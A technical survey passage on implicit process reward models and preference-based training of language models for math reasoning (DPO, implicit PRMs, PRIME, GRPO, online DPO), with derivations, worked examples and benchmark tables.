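The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice. *From r to Q* repeats it with every token as a separate choice, made in a state $s$ that consists of the prompt and the text so far. If $\pi^*$ is the model that best balances reward against the penalty for leaving the reference model, then for each token $a$

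$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for that token, if any, $s'$ is the text with the token added, and $V^*$ is the expected remaining reward under the best model, minus the remaining penalty. When only the final answer earns a reward, $r(s,a)$ is zero for every token before the last. The implicit reward of such a token is then the change in value it causes, which is a form of its advantage.

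Adding up these terms over a response gives the usual DPO loss, because the intermediate values cancel and the starting value $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both responses in a pair. A model trained on preferences between whole responses therefore defines a reward for every token, although the paper notes that the training data determine how closely this reward matches the true one.

The evidence on that point is one illustration, in which a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters scores two summaries of a post about a job interview. One summary is accurate, while the other changes a $38,000 offer to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The model gives low rewards to the altered words and scores the rest about the same in both summaries. This is encouraging, but the model can spot both errors by comparing the summary with the post, which is easier than judging whether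 a step in a calculation leads toward the right answer.

The paper also searches for text to which the DPO model assigns high probability, which in theory amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidate texts at a time instead of one improved the summaries' win rate by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and won less often, a sign of over-optimization.

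### The reward of an unfinished solution

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, extended the idea to any loss that uses this form of reward. They call the resulting scorer an implicit PRM. Let $q_k$ be the running total of the implicit rewards of the first $k$ steps:

$$q_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(u_{\le k} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_{\le k} \mid x)}.$$

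Their main proposition links this total to the rewards of complete solutions:

$$q_k = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, u_{\le k})}\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The average is over the ways the reference model would finish the solution, and $r(y)$ is the implicit reward of the finished text. The running total therefore summarizes the rewards of all continuations without the need to sample them.

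The proof is short. The quantity $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the solution's probabilities under the two models. It equals the ratio for the first $k$ steps, $e^{q_k/\beta}$, times the ratio for the continuation $c$. Averaging over the reference model's continuations leaves the first factor unchanged and turns the second into

$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c) = 1,$$

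where both probabilities are conditional on the problem and the first $k$ steps.

In the last two steps of the cookie problem, for example, the model has to multiply 8 by 12 and then divide by 16.

| Multiplication | Division | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 12 = 96 | Right | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 1.8 |
| 8 × 12 = 96 | Wrong | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 |
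| 8 × 12 = 80 | Any | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

After the correct multiplication, the reference model divides correctly 80% of the time, so the average ratio is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The ratio for the multiplication alone is the same, 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correct multiplication scores 0.1 × ln 1.6 = 0.047, and the wrong one scores 0.1 × ln 0.4 = −0.092. After the correct multiplication, a correct division adds 0.012 and a wrong division subtracts 0.069.

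### Large and small β

Yuan and colleagues also prove that the running total lies between the average reward of the continuations and the highest reward among them. It approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. These limits assume fixed rewards, so the trained model must change with $\beta$. For a fixed pair of models, changing $\beta$ only rescales the scores.

Suppose a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong answer has a reward of 0. The table shows $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$ for a step from which half of the continuations reach the right answer and for a step from which 1% do.

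| β | Half succeed | 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

*To get the running total, subtract the same quantity calculated at the start of the problem.*

At $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the experiments, the score mostly reflects whether success is possible at all. This resembles rollout methods that approve a step if any attempt succeeds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a score between the average and the maximum could be more accurate than either. The bounds don't imply this, because a value between two estimates can be further from the truth than one of them.

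### What the identity proves

The proof uses only the fact that the trained model's continuation probabilities sum to one, so the identity holds for any two language models for which the ratios are defined. It would still hold if someone trained the model with the right and wrong labels swapped, or on unrelated text. It also holds when the model has not changed from the reference, in which case every score is zero. *From r to Q* similarly observes that every language model is optimal for some reward.

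The proposition therefore guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's learned reward for complete solutions, but that reward may disagree with the answer key. If the learned reward were accurate for every solution the reference model might write, the step scores would also be accurate, in the exponential sense above. However, training covers only a few solutions per problem.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this leaves the step scores poorly determined. If a two-step solution has a total reward of 1.0, the loss is the same whether the steps contribute 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the two divisions imply different rewards for other solutions with the same first step, and only training on such solutions could distinguish them.

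### Choosing among finished solutions

Yuan and colleagues tested the method with 33,000 mathematics problems and eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the same model on these solutions with four losses. DPO and NCA, another preference loss, used pairs of correct and wrong solutions. KTO and cross-entropy used single solutions with a correct or wrong label $l$. The cross-entropy loss treats the implicit reward as the input to a classifier:

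$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,l \log \sigma(r(y)) - (1-l)\log\bigl(1 - \sigma(r(y))\bigr).$$

Each scorer then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, judging a solution by its lowest step reward. Mistral-7B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 generated the solutions. A single solution from these models was correct 39.1% of the time on average.

Over the nine combinations, the DPO scorer reached 50.4%, NCA 49.4%, cross-entropy 48.4% and KTO 45.7%. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels for the same solutions reached 47.8%. The DPO scorer beat this PRM in eight combinations and tied it in the ninth, so its lead is fairly convincing. The cross-entropy scorer's lead is small enough to be chance, but Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training.

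Implicit PRMs take more computation to use, because scoring a solution requires running both the trained model and the reference model. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions, generating and scoring them took about 40% more processor time than with an ordinary PRM. When the 70-billion-parameter model wrote them, it took 10% more.

Adding more solutions per problem improved the scorers more than adding more problems did. DPO did poorly with only two solutions per problem because many problems then had no correct-incorrect pair, whereas cross-entropy could learn from a single solution. Adding chat or programming data did not help.

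Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not help the DPO scorer either; its average went from 50.4% to 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels are noisy and that there may be a better way to train on them. The test also measured only how well the scorer chose among whole solutions, and precise step scores may matter little for that.

Two further results suggest that the proposition doesn't explain why the scores work. The original Llama model, with no reward training, already reached 45.8% by scoring solutions with its own log-probabilities. Removing the reference model from both DPO training and scoring left the average at 50.3%. Without a reference model, the identity still holds formally, but it averages over continuations made of random tokens, which give no information about the chance of success.

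### Good scorers and poor problem solvers

An implicit PRM is still a language model, so it can also solve problems itself. Yuan and colleagues compared the two abilities on MATH-500.

| Training loss | Accuracy when choosing solutions | Accuracy when solving problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

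*Accuracy in percent.*

The model trained with DPO was the best scorer but the worst at solving problems, and it solved 97 fewer out of 500 than the original model. Only the model trained with KTO, which was the weakest scorer, solved more than the original, and its gain of seven problems could be chance.

A model's ability to score solutions can diverge from its ability to write them because scoring compares the probabilities of a given text under two models, and that comparison can remain informative even when the trained model would hardly ever write the text. Likelihood displacement could produce this pattern if DPO lowered the probability of both solutions in a pair and raised the probability of worse ones, but Yuan and colleagues don't report where the probability went. Their result does show that a model can learn to separate right from wrong solutions while getting much worse at writing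 right ones. It doesn't mean that DPO must harm problem solving, since they chose $\beta$ and the other settings to build scorers, and Pang and colleagues' plain DPO run raised GSM8K accuracy by six points.

### PRIME: updating the scorer during reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using separate models for scoring and solving. Its method, PRIME, also updates the scorer continually, which makes it harder for the solver to exploit fixed weaknesses. Updating an ordinary PRM this way would require new step labels for every batch, but an implicit PRM needs only the answer checks that reinforcement learning already performs.

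The solver, the scorer and the reference model all start as copies of one SFT model. Each round then works as follows:

1. The solver writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks the answers.
2. The trainer drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the solver.
3. The scorer computes an implicit reward for every token, then trains on the answer checks with the cross-entropy loss.
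4. The solver trains on a combination of token rewards and answer checks.

For token $t$ of response $i$, the combined advantage is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\Bigl[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \bar{r}_\phi^{\,-i}\Bigr] + \Bigl[r_o(y^i) - \bar{r}_o^{\,-i}\Bigr].$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the token reward, $r_o$ is the result of the answer check, $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of later rewards, and the bars mark averages over the other responses to the prompt. If two of four responses are right, the answer part is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 for a right response and 0 − 2/3 = −0.67 for a wrong one.

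The token part adds up all the rewards from the current token onward. In the faulty egg solution, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.75 to 0 at the false division. If the token rewards matched the changes in this estimate exactly, with $\gamma = 1$ and the averages left out, the sums would be between −0.75 and −0.875 for steps 1 to 4 and zero for steps 5 and 6. The token part therefore does not penalize the correct calculations after the error, but it does penalize the sound steps before it, and those penalties cancel only over many samples.

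Summing the step rewards also carries the same risk of gaming as it does with ordinary PRMs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes this objection to the developers of another method, PURE.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. Its average score rose from 28.8% after SFT to 41.0% after 240 updates with PRIME, compared with 36.9% for training on answer checks alone. After 592 updates, the final PRIME score was 43.9%. During training, PRIME reached the same rate of correct answers as training on answer checks alone with 40% as many samples.

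The size of the advantage is uncertain. PRIME's average was 36.8% after 80 updates, 36.5% after 160 and 41.0% after 240, so the result depends heavily on when the methods are compared. On the 30 AIME problems, the two methods tied at 240 updates. The clearest difference was on MATH-500, where PRIME scored 78.2% and the other method scored 73.2%.

Cui and colleagues found that a scorer that started as a copy of the SFT model worked better than one they had trained separately on additional solutions, even when they updated the separately trained scorer during reinforcement learning. They attribute PRIME's success mainly to keeping the scorer up to date.

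*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents that take a series of actions, for example to shop on a website. It trains the scorer on pairs of attempts with a DPO loss and uses the previous version of the agent as the reference. This loss needs only a ranking of attempts, so the method also works where the right-or-wrong labels that PRIME uses are unavailable.

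### Can implicit rewards locate errors?

Gao and colleagues compared how well scorers choose among finished solutions and, using ProcessBench, how well they find the first error. They tested both because choosing among finished solutions doesn't show whether a scorer can locate an error.

They also trained an alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM). It averages the log-ratio over the tokens so far,

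$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i \le t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

and trains this average to predict the final result after every token, not just at the end. Over many solutions, the score of an opening then reflects how often such openings succeed.

| Base model | Choosing solutions: DPO | Choosing: cross-entropy | Choosing: IPVRM | Finding errors: DPO | Finding: cross-entropy | Finding: IPVRM |
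|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

*The first three columns of results show accuracy in percent, and the last three show ProcessBench scores.*

The scorers were almost equally good at choosing solutions, but IPVRM was clearly better at finding errors. This supports the argument that training only on complete solutions leaves the step scores poorly determined. Part of the gap may instead come from formatting, which differs between the ProcessBench solutions and the training solutions. Gao and colleagues cite *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) for evidence that implicit rewards depend heavily on superficial features of the wording, which would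 make them sensitive to formatting differences.

Even IPVRM provides little information about single tokens. Gao and colleagues tried 2,500 possible next tokens in partial solutions and finished each resulting solution once. The change in score from adding the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. The running score was a better predictor, ranking a successful case above an unsuccessful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weak correlation is unsurprising because one token seldom decides the outcome of a long solution, but it casts doubt on treating token rewards as precise credit assignment.

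The same paper reports less favorable results for PRIME. Compared with GRPO on answer checks alone, PRIME's average accuracy on mathematics was 0.7 and 0.9 points higher for the two Qwen models and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower for the two Llama models. IPVRM's rewards improved on GRPO by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When the scorer was updated during training and most sampled answers to a prompt had the same label, the scorer's accuracy fell toward chance and the solver ended up worse than with a frozen scorer. Giving more weight to the rarer label prevented this.

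### Thresholds and copied labels

An implicit PRM needs a cutoff to mark a step as wrong, and the obvious choice of zero has little justification. The running total of step rewards starts at zero for every problem, which limits how high the rewards of correct solutions can go. If a fraction $p$ of the reference model's solutions are correct, their average implicit reward can be at most $\beta \ln(1/p)$. For $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is 0.035, which the cross-entropy classifier converts to a 51% chance of being correct, so it can assign a high probability to a solution being wrong but not to a typical correct solution being right.

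Researchers therefore choose the cutoff from data. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the cutoff that scores best on the MATH part of ProcessBench, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the GSM8K part. Both parts are included in the test, so the published scores are somewhat inflated.

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses only final answers but trains an ordinary step classifier. As in *Full-Step-DPO*, every step gets the label of the final answer, so sound steps in failed solutions count as wrong. To limit the effect of these labeling errors, the model divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a neutral "buffer", and the buffer can count toward either label.

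Suppose the model gives a sound step in a failed solution a probability of 0.2 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.7 for the buffer. The loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 without the buffer and −ln(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.22 with it. A model could assign all its probability to the buffer and learn nothing, so FreePRM includes the buffer in the loss at random, with a probability equal to the buffer's own value. It also removes the buffer from the last step and gives that step more weight, because the last step is most closely tied to the answer.

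FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.3 for EurusPRM, an implicit PRM, and 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels. A model with the same base as FreePRM but trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels scored only 28.9. Sun and colleagues' results vary a lot, however. FreePRM scored 49.1 with 20% of the training data but 41.7 with 40%.

Other evidence on copied or inferred labels is less encouraging. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels and concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. Zheng and colleagues list other substitutes for step labels, including comparing against a single reference solution and transferring knowledge from a model that scores whole answers.

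### The process rewards inside GRPO

Reinforcement learning on final answers can also assign different credit to different steps without any scorer. GRPO samples a group of solutions to one problem and gives every token of solution $i$ the same advantage,

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that solutions often begin with the same text. Tokens in a shared opening receive an update from every solution that contains them. The sum of these updates is the same as if GRPO had scored the opening by the average result of those solutions, which is a rollout estimate of the opening's Q-value.

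Suppose three of six solutions to the egg problem are right, so each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Three solutions begin with the same sentence, and only one of them is right. The shared sentence therefore gets a total advantage of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Scoring the sentence by its success rate of one third instead gives it an advantage of (1/3 − 1/2) ÷ 0.5 = −1/3 in each of the three solutions, which also adds up to −1.

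The proof assumes that the loss weights all tokens equally and that training makes one update per batch. Like the identity behind implicit PRMs, it restates an existing calculation and adds no information about the steps. The estimate is also noisy because it relies on the few solutions that happen to share an opening.

Sullivan and Koller checked how often solutions in the same group shared an opening while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With six solutions per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening, and with 36 per group, every group had one. A single shared first word is enough to count, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of a solution gets its own credit. The shared portion grew considerably during training, as the model's solutions became more alike.

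They consider it a flaw that an opening's influence grows with the number of solutions that share it. In the example, GRPO makes the opening less likely even though one of its solutions is right, and the three copies triple the effect. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of solutions that share it. However, common openings matter more for the model's average accuracy, which is a reason for the original weighting. λ-GRPO trades some of that benefit for more exploration.

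In a toy task where most paths near the best one carried a penalty, λ-GRPO found and kept the best path far more often than GRPO. Sullivan and Koller compared the methods on mathematics using two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, each trained with and without a KL penalty. λ-GRPO reached its highest validation accuracy in fewer updates than GRPO in all four comparisons. On MATH-500, it scored 3.2 to 8.0 points higher than GRPO in three comparisons and 3.2 points lower in the fourth.

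## Fresh samples, online training and the need for the extra term

GRPO samples new solutions from the model throughout training, while standard DPO uses pairs collected in advance. Iterative RPO is a middle case that resamples between rounds. The age of the samples affects accuracy, and it may also affect whether DPO needs a likelihood term.

### Why old pairs lose value

Suppose a model makes the false division 192 ÷ 12 = 15 in 10% of its solutions to the egg problem, and DPO cuts this to 0.1%. The old pairs contain the mistake as often as before, so training keeps targeting an error the model now rarely makes. If the model has meanwhile started to treat a dozen as 10, the old pairs contain no example of that mistake.

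*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that the DPO loss barely constrains responses missing from the data. If one model minimizes the loss, so does any other model with the same probability ratios among the responses in the data, however it divides the remaining probability among other responses. In a simplified setting without overlap between responses, one training step changes a response's implicit reward in proportion to how often it occurs in the data.

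*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes another problem with fixed pairs. When an answer key determines the preferences, the correct solution is always preferred, so the loss has no finite optimum and training pushes the wrong solution's probability toward zero for any $\beta$. This can also lower the probability of text that the wrong solution shares with correct ones. Fresh sampling limits this effect because once the model stops writing a wrong solution, that solution no longer appears as a rejected response.

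### From offline to online

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the range of methods by the number of updates, $s$, between refreshes of the sampler, which is the copy of the model that generates the training solutions.

- Offline training never refreshes the sampler.
- Iterative training refreshes it after each round, which in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs lasted up to 5,000 updates.
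- Semi-online training refreshes it every few updates. Lanchantin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100.
- Online training refreshes it after every update, so $s = 1$.

A larger $s$ makes training easier to parallelize, because the sampler can generate the solutions for the next $s$ updates all at once.

The number of updates only roughly measures how stale the samples are, because a higher learning rate moves the model further with each update. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) cites a derivation in which the bias from stale samples in GRPO grows with the product of staleness and the learning rate.

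### How GRPO compares with online DPO

GRPO's advantage $a_i$ is the reward of solution $i$ minus the average of its group of $G$ solutions, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight solutions to the egg problem are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_i \sum_t \min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}\, a_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, a_i\bigr),$$

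where $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the sampler. Clipping removes the reward for raising a good token's ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ or lowering a bad token's below $1-\varepsilon$. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

With fresh samples, every ratio is 1. If $\hat p$ is the share of right solutions in the group, the gradient becomes

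$$\sum_i a_i\, g_i = G\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,\bigl(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\bigr),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of solution $i$'s log-probability and the bars mark averages. GRPO therefore pushes right solutions up and wrong ones down with equal total weight, as DPO does. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a sum over all correct-incorrect pairs.

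Online DPO trains on one right and one wrong solution from the current model. If the trainer also replaces the reference with the current model before every update, the margin is always zero and the step follows $(\beta/2)(g_w - g_l)$. This is GRPO's direction estimated from a single pair. The coefficient $\beta$ then only scales the step and no longer keeps the model near its starting point.

For fresh samples, this direction also raises accuracy on average. Let $p$ be the probability that the model solves the problem. Since $p$ is the total probability of all right solutions, and any gain for them is a loss for the wrong ones,

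$$\mathbb{E}[g_w] = \frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g_l] = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g_w - g_l] = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

A particular chosen solution can still lose probability, but with small updates and enough fresh samples, the total probability of all correct solutions rises. Training on old pairs does not guarantee this increase.

GRPO and online DPO weight problems differently. Lanchantin and colleagues' version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a problem the model solves 50% of the time gets, on average, 2.8 times the weight of one it solves 10% of the time. For online DPO with eight samples per problem, the factor is 1.7, because any problem with at least one right and one wrong solution contributes one pair.

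### Meta's comparison

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems. They removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left about 257,000 for training. For each DPO pair, they picked a correct and an incorrect solution at random.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
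|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

*Accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 answers per problem.*

All four methods with fresh samples beat offline DPO on all three test sets. They led by 3.5 to 5.2 points on Math500 and by 2.4 to 3.2 on the 1,980 NuminaMath problems. The differences among the four are too small to rank them, especially since the reported errors measure variation across repeated answers from one trained model, not across repeated training runs. Refreshing the sampler every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update.

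Using more samples in each update made little difference. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four solutions per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. Averaging the DPO loss over every correct-incorrect pair in a group did not noticeably improve on using a single random pair, and adding the GRPO loss to it did not noticeably help either. These results fit the gradient comparison above, since the variants estimate much the same gradient direction.

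On open-ended chat, where a reward model chose the best and worst responses, fresh samples again clearly beat offline DPO. Refreshing the sampler every 100 updates was too unstable, perhaps because one pass through the 1,000 training prompts took only about 32 updates, so the sampler would have stayed the same for three passes. Online DPO on chat alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3%.

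*ReNCE* (2026) calls the evidence comparing online DPO with GRPO inconclusive, partly because both methods stayed below 60% on Math500. The low scores are largely due to the starting model and don't invalidate a comparison between methods trained from it, but the tie may not hold for stronger models. *ReNCE* reports that its own contrastive method outperforms online DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues did not test GRPO with older samples. In *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), which sets staleness to 32, GRPO leveled off at a lower accuracy than the paper's own method, and another variant collapsed intermittently. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reuses samples for longer by loosening the clipping range and vetoing some negative updates. When samples were refreshed every four updates, the veto never took effect, but the looser range still raised average accuracy from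 47.3% to 47.7%.

### Entropy, length and the reference model

The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is high when many tokens are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, entropy fell sharply under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, although average solution length stayed stable. Measured entropy did not fall in the offline run, but that measurement used solutions from the original model and could have missed a fall. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss did not reliably keep entropy stable.

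Updating the reference model mattered more. With a fixed reference, online DPO on mathematics could collapse into very short responses, and validation accuracy fell too. The semi-online and online runs in the table therefore updated the reference along with the sampler. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect the collapse happens because response lengths cluster around two values, one very short and one very long. The short responses were also more often correct early in training.

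The DPO weight may amplify this. As the model drifts from a fixed reference, its own samples become more likely under it than under the reference, and the difference adds up over long samples. Suppose the log-probability difference averages 0.02 per token and $\beta = 0.1$. A 1,500-token solution then has an implicit reward of 3.0 and a 100-token solution 0.2. If the short one is correct, the margin is −2.8 and the pair has a weight of 0.94. If the long one is correct, the weight is 0.06. Pairs that favor the short response would therefore have the most influence on training. Refreshing the reference returns both weights to 0.5. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

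### Why the likelihood term stopped helping

Lanchantin and colleagues added an NLL term with a coefficient of 1.0 to semi-online and online DPO on mathematics. The term improved neither validation accuracy nor entropy. They explain that chosen log-probabilities were not falling much without it, so there was little for it to correct.

The runs in the main table appear to use plain DPO. The paper gives the loss without the NLL term, lists no coefficient for it among the settings of those runs, and treats the NLL runs as additional experiments. Online DPO therefore apparently reached 58.7% without the term. The paper does not test the term with offline DPO, so it does not show whether fresh samples made the term unnecessary.

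In Pang and colleagues' first round on GSM8K, the same term had raised accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1%. The two set-ups differ in many ways:

| | Pang and colleagues | Lanchantin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-70B-chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Updates between refreshes | Up to 5,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Reference model | Replaced after each round | Replaced with each refresh |
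| Training problems | About 7,500, with up to ten pairs each | About 257,000, with one pair each time |
| Chosen solutions | The model's own and human-written ones | The model's own |

Whether the likelihood term is needed may depend on how often the samples are refreshed. For fresh samples, $\mathbb{E}[g_w]$ and $\mathbb{E}[g_w - g_l]$ both point along $\nabla p$, so apart from the division by length, the likelihood term pushes in the same average direction as DPO. Thousands of updates into a round, the samples are no longer fresh and the two directions can differ, so the term may add something that DPO lacks.

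However, infrequent refreshes are not enough to make the term useful. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained in only three rounds, and adding the term lowered accuracy. The paper concludes that the term helps when the SFT model is substantially underfitting, meaning that it has not yet learned its training solutions well. The paper's best model had three epochs of SFT before preference training. This is the most direct test of any of the explanations, and it suggests that the starting model matters more than the refresh rate.

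This explanation also fits the other comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already gone through extensive SFT and DPO with a likelihood term at Meta, while Llama-2-70B-chat solved only 55.6% of GSM8K problems. It fits less well with Pang and colleagues' finding that plain DPO also did badly after SFT on the chosen solutions, though that SFT may have been too short to make up for the weaker starting point.

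*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* also found that how much an SFT loss helped depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B improved mainly through its own samples, whereas Phi-3-mini needed SFT on existing solutions. With the full method, raising the maximum SFT weight from 0 to 0.5 increased Llama's GSM8K score only from 42.1% to 43.0%, which is within sampling error.

Learning rates are an untested explanation and are hard to compare. Lanchantin and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but they also raised epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimizer, to $10^{-4}$ to prevent sudden divergence. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its recent size plus epsilon. With their limit on the total gradient, an average-sized gradient in an 8-billion-parameter model is at most about $10^{-5}$, so the larger epsilon cuts the step for such a parameter to a tenth or less. These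 smaller updates could be one reason chosen solutions kept their probability. Neither paper compared fixed and refreshed reference models with and without the extra term.

### Displacement inside GRPO

Fresh samples do not prevent likelihood displacement for individual solutions. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem, made one GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solutions. They restored the original model before each new problem. In three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, some correct solutions barely gained probability, and some lost it. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement, a weaker condition than the displacement seen in DPO.

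In the worst cases, the wrong solutions were often nearly right. One task was to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong solution listed the primes correctly but dropped 29 at the end and answered 8 instead of 9. Penalizing the whole solution also penalizes the correct list. Deng and colleagues extend the CHES score from pairs to groups. The ten problems with the highest scores included five or six of the ten most affected problems, compared with about two expected by chance.

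Ignoring wrong solutions altogether usually raised the probability of correct ones much more than ordinary GRPO did, but accuracy was worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 41.1% with ordinary GRPO. As in Yan and colleagues' DPO experiments, a larger rise in the likelihood of sampled correct solutions did not mean higher accuracy.

Their own method, NTHR, weakens the penalty only on the tokens in wrong solutions that, when penalized, most reduce the likelihood of correct solutions. Its average score was higher than GRPO's in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. However, the averages give 30 AIME problems the same weight as 500 MATH problems. A single AIME problem accounts for most of the smallest gain, and on MATH-500 NTHR beat GRPO in only three of the five comparisons.

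Displacement can be more serious for agents that search for information. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links it to a collapse of GRPO training. In one pair, the correct answer is "North Queensland Cowboys" and the wrong one is "North Queensland", so GRPO penalizes an attempt almost identical to the correct one. Long wrong attempts with low likelihood can also dominate the gradient because they contribute many tokens.

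### Learning from wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models with each half of the usual signal separately. One version only raised the probability of correct samples, and the other only lowered the probability of wrong ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded.

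| Training signal | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct samples at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

*Success rates in percent.*

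Training on wrong samples alone scored within a point of GRPO when the model had one attempt per problem, and it kept the model's solutions varied. Training on correct samples alone reduced that variety, and the model could no longer solve some problems that the original model could solve in 256 attempts. On AIME, the differences at 256 attempts are only a few problems out of 30.

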